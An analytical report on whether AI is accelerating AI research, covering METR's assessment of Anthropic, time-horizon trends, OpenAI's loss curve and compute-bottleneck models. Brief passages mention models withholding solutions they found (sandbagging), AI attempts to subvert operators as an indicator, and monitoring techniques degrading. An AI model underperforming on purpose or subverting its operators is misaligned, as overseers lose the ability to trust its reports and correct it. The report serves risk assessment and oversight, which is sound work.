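The other document is METR's independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR did not try the unreleased models itself or ask to.

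The dates on which models became available to most employees were especially useful because they let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz notes that with the public models alone, an observer could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. That argument is much harder to make with the internal models included.

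The main results, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa report them, are these:

| What METR estimated | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Rise in AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
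| The same rise under other reasonable methods of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Substantial uncertainty |

The first row is a judgement that most of the METR team shared, and it rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The 95% interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Changing those assumptions produces the much wider range in the third row, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

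METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its progress accelerated less than it seemed. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper, and that models were increasingly reaching the top of the benchmarks.

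METR makes clear that the 80% figure is a guess. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Using the index figure of 1.9 instead gives about 1.7. Whether this meets Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI must account for all of the doubling or only most of it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks the company has already met the threshold. She also estimates that a doubling on this scale requires a labour uplift of perhaps ten.

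Anthropic itself stopped just short of that. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus for the company's share offering, filed in late October, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Cotra, the company said in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so a company that thought it would soon meet the threshold was already close to meeting the rule as written.

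### How late was the recognition?

The answer depends on whose recognition counts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic rates the risk from automated research as very low |
| May | METR publishes its criticism of the February report |
| July 15 | Date of the models that METR later thinks may have crossed the threshold |
| August 14 | Anthropic says publicly that the speed-up is not yet a factor of two; its private report calls a factor above two plausible |
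| First week of November | Anthropic says it may imminently meet the threshold |
| November 5 | METR says the July models may already have crossed it |

If the July models had crossed the threshold, the lag for the public was at least 113 days, or nearly four months. Anthropic published its report 30 days into that period, and METR published its review 83 days later. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic's models would have improved over the 113 days by about as much as they used to in seven and a half months.

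Anthropic's leadership learned of the possibility much sooner, since the private August report already called it plausible. Because they could act, the detection lag in the strict sense was at most about a month from July 15, plus however long the pace had already been above two. Most of the public delay came from cautious wording and the time an outside review takes, and better tests at Anthropic would not reduce either.

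Anthropic may also not have been late to recognise the crossing. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one, fit the data quite well. dprkay guesses that the pace is about double now but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. If so, the August statement was correct, and Anthropic recognised the crossing within weeks or even in advance. The public data aren't enough to tell, and METR called an earlier crossing "plausible", which is compatible with there not having been one.

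A defender of Anthropic could go further and argue that the threshold worked as intended. It is meant to give warning before the danger is serious, and METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. A delay of a few months does much less harm to an early warning than to a final one. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the case as a near-disaster. But a warning is useful only while there is still time to respond, and at a doubled pace that time runs out twice as fast.

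It is also unclear what an earlier warning would have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unilaterally and its central business plan is to have AI improve AI. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had called in September for the industry to slow down, without waiting for METR's report. If Anthropic would have carried on anyway, recognising the speed-up late did little direct harm at the company. This reasoning doesn't extend to governments and rival developers, which had only the public sentence to go on.

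Statistical uncertainty alone leaves it unclear whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of two. If the uncertainty around the index figure of 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread implied by the upper end of METR's interval, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds two. Someone who weighs a miss and a false alarm equally would then say that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold, while someone who thinks a miss is at least twice as bad would act as if it had.

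This case best supports the conclusion that a factor-of-two speed-up can stay in dispute for months at a company that measures it, publishes reports and gives outsiders access. It is weaker evidence about true misses, in which assessors are confident that a capability is absent and turn out to be wrong, because Anthropic's assessors were never that confident. The case is also a poor guide to other companies. Researchers know the dates because Anthropic cooperated, and a developer that shared less could have a longer lag that nobody could measure.

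### What the redactions hide

Readers can check part of METR's reasoning by fitting a line to the index scores in the public report, as dprkay did. But the index supports a wide range of conclusions, and METR's confidence came partly from other evidence.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it saw but couldn't describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates would show outsiders whether the research itself had sped up or the models had only become better at benchmarks. The details of bottlenecks would help them judge how long the acceleration can continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this for themselves.

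The redactions matter most for the estimate of AI's share of the speed-up. They hide METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause, as well as at least one rival explanation. In a passage that dprkay quotes, an Anthropic researcher gives a favoured interpretation of the data, but the explanation is replaced by a note that Anthropic has redacted a factor other than AI. Outsiders can't tell whether this factor is minor or would account for much of the speed-up. The threshold applies only if AI is a plausible cause, so they can't properly check whether Anthropic has met its own rule.

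METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He called the details commercially sensitive and repeated the company's concern about speeding up its rivals. If that concern is right, publishing the details would speed up the process that the threshold is meant to detect. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the material in confidence without that risk, but the public would still have to rely on that reader's judgement as well as METR's.

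METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests for information, although METR got more access than it had expected.

METR disclosed two possible influences on its judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Testers elsewhere describe the same pressure, and the former METR researcher who spoke to Axios said of the companies that "you have to stay on their good side".

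Other outside reviews of the August report had access to less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the section on models with harmful aims, using only the company's internal version of the report. It appeared on October 20, more than two months after the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested its own external review but had not done so when *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, appeared.

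## Is progress gradual and visible enough to give warning?

A critic of the argument could find the Anthropic case reassuring. People disagreed for months about whether research there had doubled in speed, but some evidence of the change had been public since the spring. If AI research capability always develops in small steps that many people can see, assessors can't stay badly wrong for long, and a missed capability deserves little extra weight.

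### Reasons to expect a warning

AI capabilities have mostly improved along smooth curves. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) judged that progress that year was probably somewhat faster than before but had involved no very large jumps, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs far bigger than GPT-4's. *WeirdML Time Horizons* shows a similar pattern on a separate set of machine-learning tasks. The length of task that the best model could handle doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes of human work for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These lengths are rough because a language model estimated the human hours.

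AI also takes over research piece by piece. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Without human help, they finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Staff who hand over such tasks every day learn which ones the agents can do, and they should see the failures disappear one kind at a time.

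In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect gradual change. They expect the effects of AI, like those of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, to take decades, because organisations need a long time to turn a new method into useful products and then to change how people work. This is convincing for hospitals and banks but less so for an AI company, which builds the tool itself and doesn't have to wait for a customer to adopt it. At OpenAI, agent use rose from less than one working day per human working day to more than three in a single summer.

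*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a related view, that AI is a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already use. The report followed a July 2025 workshop with experts, where participants did not agree on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

### Gradual progress can still be fast

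A gradual trend has no jumps, but it may still move quickly. The next table shows how much the length of task that AI can handle grows between reviews. The first two doubling times are ryan_greenblatt's, and the third is METR's from November 2026.

| Doubling time | Review every 3 months | Review every 6 months | Review every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run average) | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
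| 135 days (2025) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.5 times |
| 3.6 months (late 2026) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

A company that used to review its models once a year would now have to review them about every six months to face the same amount of change each time. The pace also rose in steps. The doubling time in 2024 was 185 days, which falls between the first two rows, so the trend became nearly twice as steep without an obvious break in any single year.

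Smooth automation can also cause a sharp rise in output. If AI does a share *s* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, the team finishes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. At 50% automation it works twice as fast, at 80% five times, at 90% ten times and at 95% twenty times. The five percentage points from 90% to 95% add more speed than the first ninety did. Someone who tracked only *s* would see it climb steadily and might expect its effects to do the same. People also have to check what AI produces, which makes the rise less steep. The formula gives the labour uplift, not the research speed-up.

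### How METR measures the trend

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that progress is smooth. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted, and it uses the time people needed as the measure of difficulty. For each model it fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 7 hours or less.

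METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

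METR needed harder tasks because of benchmark saturation, where models solve nearly everything in a test and their scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In March, METR (2026) described its older set as about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. By then, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. At the current pace, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

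Replacing the tasks is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of specialist work, which costs nearly $1 million at $300 an hour. It is also slow, and more money can't speed it up much, because timing people on a month-long task takes at least a month. If the trend continues, the best public models will reach a horizon of one working month in about nine months, so testers would have to start building month-long tasks now.

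The trend is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

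For early warning, though, the estimate for the newest model matters most. If AI progress suddenly doubled in speed, the newest model's horizon would be twice what the old trend predicted after 3.6 months. METR's uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction, so only then would the model reach the edge of the margin of error. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that METR has limited capacity and may lack measurements for some time after a release or skip a release entirely. The page covers public models, so a developer may have used a model internally for months before this delay begins.

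Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a single estimate. In January, her median guess was that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. At a doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours in February would have become about 70 by late November. But METR's figure on its new, harder tasks was 27, close to her January guess. Either the old tasks overstated Opus 4.6's ability, or 27 hours on the new tasks takes more ability than 27 hours on the old ones. If a developer set a capability threshold in hours, a model might cross it on one set of tasks but not the other.

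The same proportional increase in task length is harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed almost in a straight line. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A chart of time horizons could show a burst of progress as models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range, even if the underlying improvement was steady.

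### Where the tests are weakest

METR also tested models on work that requires judgement and gives no quick answer. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but he thought researchers needed to do much more work to understand the results.

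These weaknesses are the best current evidence that there will be warning before full automation. An AI system that can't tell a useful experiment from a useless one still needs people to choose the direction, and it would have to improve at this before it could replace them. But assessors may have trouble seeing that improvement. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design a year ago and rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These grades are so broad that a model could improve a great deal without moving up a grade. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

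The evidence for acceleration has the same gap, because the three measures on which Epoch AI found a faster pace in April all concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI tested how well eight curves, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date, predicted later models from earlier ones. The best fit was a separate line for reasoning models that rose two to three times as fast, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data couldn't determine the growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, so someone who relied on it alone would have missed the change. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training.

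Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the popular trend lines exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's tasks. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated.

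If that is right, current tests are more likely to produce false alarms than misses. It is less clear how far to trust the ratios. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would trail the benchmarks by five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, but would not hit a ceiling. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not exceed 80% success at any task length. Naam responds to this objection and to the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. He has little evidence about Anthropic, because the company has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

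### A break in OpenAI's loss record

Researchers can use pretraining loss to test whether trends stay smooth, without writing harder questions. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower when it gives more probability to the text that comes next. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use loss as a common measure.

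*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate of improvement but less than five months at the new one. Plans based on extending the smooth trend in January would therefore have expected these capabilities years too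 late.

AI need not be the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described Spud, a model from around March, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had not been able to use before. gw is not certain of this, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

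OpenAI's figures give gw some support. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out within about a year of GPT-3.5. At 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. The slow period was therefore probably a quick fall followed by a long, nearly flat stretch. OpenAI had managed quick falls before AI could do much research.

Loss breaks from its trend, but Epoch AI's capabilities index and a second index called MCI do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes an explanation that METR proposed on December 5. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. A model could then be much better at predicting text but gain less from reasoning at length, so its benchmark scores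 would rise only at the usual rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

Whatever the cause, the public learned of the break about nine months after it began. OpenAI couldn't have recognised a new slope from one model in February, but it could see each later result as it came in. Pachocki says that publishing the record took some consideration because it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's loss curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that developers rarely share such data. He also warns that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so the loss curve would look normal if AI sped up only that stage.

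### Which indicators would reveal a speed-up?

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures of how far AI has automated its own development and of the consequences. They object that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and barely measure the ability to choose research ideas. They also see little data on consequences, such as how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. The table combines some of their indicators with what developers had published by early December 2026.

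| Indicator | What it could reveal | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | Whether models could do the work | Results for many public models |
| How researchers divide their time | Which parts of the job people have handed over | Figures from OpenAI |
| Spending on AI compared with staff | Whether AI is replacing human labour | OpenAI's agent use relative to labour costs |
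| Pretraining loss | Whether base models are improving faster | Curves from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Division of computing power | Which kinds of work are growing | Estimates from public sources |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has begun to set the direction | Suitable for confidential reports to governments |
| Attempts by AI to subvert its operators | Whether automated work is trustworthy | Suitable for confidential reports to governments |
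| Errors that escaped human review | Whether oversight is keeping up | Companies need the most effort to collect this |

No single indicator is enough. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, but spending on agents can rise because they are useful or because they are wasteful. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. For example, they argue that AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions could be a significant concern if people were also finding more defects in its work.

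OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing such data. Its November update covers agent use, researchers' time and opinions, code changes, experiments and its models' scores on a capabilities index. This improves on the general statements that OpenAI and Google had given METR in May. In September, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of research activity, because research has many other bottlenecks. Outsiders can also learn more from the public figures about how much work AI does than about whether it has started to decide what work to do, which would be a clearer sign of full automation.

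On November 30, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published a *Technical primer* on how AI is being used to build AI. The primer explains the feedback loop this creates and warns that a speed-up could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that progress had already outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the system.

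People who monitor AI systems may also see less in future. AISI's *Technical primer* on monitorability (December 2, 2026) defines the term as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that people still poorly understand how well they work. It also warns, as it did in its May report *Loss of Oversight*, that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

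That could weaken one way of catching a missed capability. An assessor who reads a model's written reasoning may notice that it found a solution and then withheld it, or that it failed only because a tool was missing. If that reasoning became less informative, the assessor would have little evidence beyond a low score. The company can still track the overall pace of research by counting experiments and comparing one generation of models with the next, however opaque each model's thinking becomes.

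### Could new evidence settle the dispute?

The experts at CSET's workshop doubted that progress would be gradual and visible enough to give warning. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, so both can fit the same new data into their own view. CSET concluded that extreme scenarios might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It still recommended collecting more indicators, and noted that most available information came from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

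The argument over OpenAI's loss record fits this description well. Someone who expects automated research to compound can treat the steeper fall in loss as the start of that compounding, while gw attributes it to OpenAI working through two years of stored research. If gw is right, the fall should slow once that research is used up. If AI is driving the improvement, the fall should stay steep or get steeper, provided the supply of chips grows no faster than before. Two or three more generations of models could show which account is right. gw estimates that the last two generations were five to six months apart, so this could take more than a year. By then, at METR's current doubling time, the length of task that AI can handle would have grown more than tenfold.

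CSET is therefore too pessimistic about the present and about right on the future. Evidence since the workshop has made it hard to argue that AI is only a slightly better programming tool, at least at Anthropic. METR found that progress there had roughly doubled and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Sceptics such as Naam now use company data to argue about how much real work AI can do, and more data can answer that question. Past progress can't show whether returns to research will hold up once people are no longer involved. But a developer that gives extra weight to misses doesn't need to settle that question. If it acts at a 10% probability, the evidence only has to put its estimate above or below 10%.

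The argument that progress is gradual mainly weakens the third premise, that people who could act recognise the capability late. It doesn't affect the first two, because a gradual speed-up is still a speed-up and the developer still uses the model at once. How much it weakens the third depends on who is observing. A developer that tracks its own tasks, experiments and loss every week has a good chance of noticing the speed-up within a few months, although even an ideal monitor needs time to distinguish a small change from noise. Governments and rival companies see what the developer chooses to publish, so gradual progress can look sudden to them.

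If each model is only a little better than the last, assessors who underestimate one are also likely to be off by only a few months of progress rather than years. That is reassuring for harms that grow with the size of the error, such as months of rework, but much less so for theft. Once a model is worth stealing, a thief needs only one chance, even if progress up to that point was gradual.

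## Would limits on computing power contain the damage?

A model whose research ability nobody noticed gives its developer more researchers but no more chips. Sceptics of runaway progress think this limits the damage, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which ideas work. Once automated researchers have enough ideas to keep every chip busy, adding more researchers only leaves more ideas waiting to be tested. And because good ideas get harder to find, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow down.

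Automated researchers also need chips to run, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

### A ceiling on research output

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection with a production function, a formula economists use to turn inputs into output:

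*Y* = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power and *L* is research labour, whether human or automated. All three start at 1. The weight α sets how much computing power matters relative to labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is above 0, the two are substitutes, so a team short of chips can make up for it by choosing its experiments more carefully. When ρ is below 0, they are complements, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. Many economists instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

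If *K* stays at 1 and ρ is below 0, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and *Y* cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). The table gives the pace of progress when α is 0.5.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a ceiling of 4 lets a developer do a year's research in three months. The value of ρ also makes little difference at first, since ten times the labour makes progress roughly two to three times as fast in every row.

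Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI has cited an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling just under 6. Forethought considers these estimates a poor guide to AI research because they usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher at a company as good as its best would speed up progress sixfold.

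Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so chips would become a serious constraint only late in an explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more computing power for training within a year. These numbers rest partly on the judgement that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, which comes from conversations with researchers, not measurements.

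### What the companies' spending suggests

The only direct estimate for AI companies comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the computing used for training. If chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants research at the lowest cost will shift its spending towards chips. A larger shift implies that the two substitute for each other more easily.

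In the basic version of the model, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The other version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and the estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

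The answer reverses because training runs grew so much. Chips became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more computing per employee, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a single frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a falling share of their money on staff. If people could easily have replaced those experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards people.

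Better algorithms alone don't get around this constraint. They reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the full training run by the same proportion, so the company can run no more experiments at near-frontier scale than before.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-scale experiments therefore never changes in their data, although their second version is supposed to measure how companies respond to changes in it. They acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The basic version's result also depends heavily on how chip prices are calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just within the range for complements and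 would imply a ceiling of over 300 with equal weights.

Whitfill and Wu also work out what an explosion would require in each case. If labour and computing are substitutes, the returns to research effort, *r*, only have to exceed 1, as in the feedback loop without a computing limit. If they are complements, ideas would have to get so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

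When ρ is 0, there is no ceiling, but the condition is still harder to meet because better software increases only the labour half of research effort. If labour and computing power have equal weights, *r* would have to exceed 2. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* were between about 1.2 and 1.9. If those figures describe research effort as a whole, a shortage of chips could stop progress from compounding even without a hard limit.

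### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Some evidence suggests that limits on computing power do contain the damage. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Of the 6,930-fold efficiency gain they could explain between 2012 and 2023, all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. A researcher who tested such a change only on a small model could easily conclude that it was barely useful.

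But if a benefit grows predictably with scale, researchers can run several small experiments and extrapolate instead of running a full-sized test. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate from very small scales and might learn to do it better. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can rely on experiments a thousandth the size of its largest training run gets a thousand times as many useful results. That is a one-off gain, so automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to escape the constraint.

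Forethought also notes that over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. A growing research workforce may have made up the difference, but that would mean researchers can substitute for experiments, which the strict version of the objection rules out.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the strictest position. Their model assumes that investment in computing power drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-driven explosion, and the length of task AI can handle grows in proportion to the growth in computing. The assumption fitted 2019 to 2025, when task length and computing both grew at constant rates. It fits 2026 less well, at least at Anthropic, where METR was confident that faster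 growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration.

### Why AI has to get both cheaper and more capable

Tadepalli considers a different shortage, of chips to run the automated researchers on. His model has a fixed number of people, *L*, and a fixed stock of chips that does the work of *X* researchers. AI can do a share *s* of research tasks, and people do the rest. Total research output can't exceed either of two limits:

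- *L* + *X*, the whole workforce, however many tasks AI can do
- *L*/(1 − *s*)^(1/(1 − σ)), the most that people can support by doing the remaining tasks, however cheap AI becomes

σ measures how easily one research task can stand in for another, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, AI can do half the tasks, and the chips can do the work of another 9,000 people. By his formula, research output is about 4.2 times what it would be without AI. Output would level off at 5.9 times the no-AI level if AI kept getting cheaper to run but couldn't do any new tasks. It would level off at 10 times if AI could do more and more tasks but got no cheaper, because the same chips would have to cover more work. If the cost of running AI halved and it could do 80% of tasks, output would rise to about 14 times.

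Efficiency improvements are more likely to fall short than capability improvements, since they had the lower returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. For capability, he calculates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

A missed capability is mainly an error about *s*, because the assessors thought AI could do fewer research tasks than it can. That error can hide a large jump in output, but the jump can't lead to sustained acceleration unless AI also keeps getting cheaper to run. Tadepalli's model may still make an explosion look too likely, because it leaves out the chips that experiments need.

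Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the whole loop is to sustaining itself. A 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch AI's index, which they use to measure capability, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15% for one improvement to lead to another of the same size. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think this figure is rising.

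The 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that has efficiency improving tenfold a year. If that is right and inputs are still only tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already sustaining itself. They also expect growth spurts that end on their own. For example, if the low-level code that runs the chips achieves half its possible speed, AI can double the code's speed once but can't improve it further.

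### What a doubled pace implies about labour

Evidence from Anthropic gives a rough check on how much a lack of chips is slowing research. Cotra starts from METR's finding that the company's pace had about doubled and works out how much more labour that must have taken.

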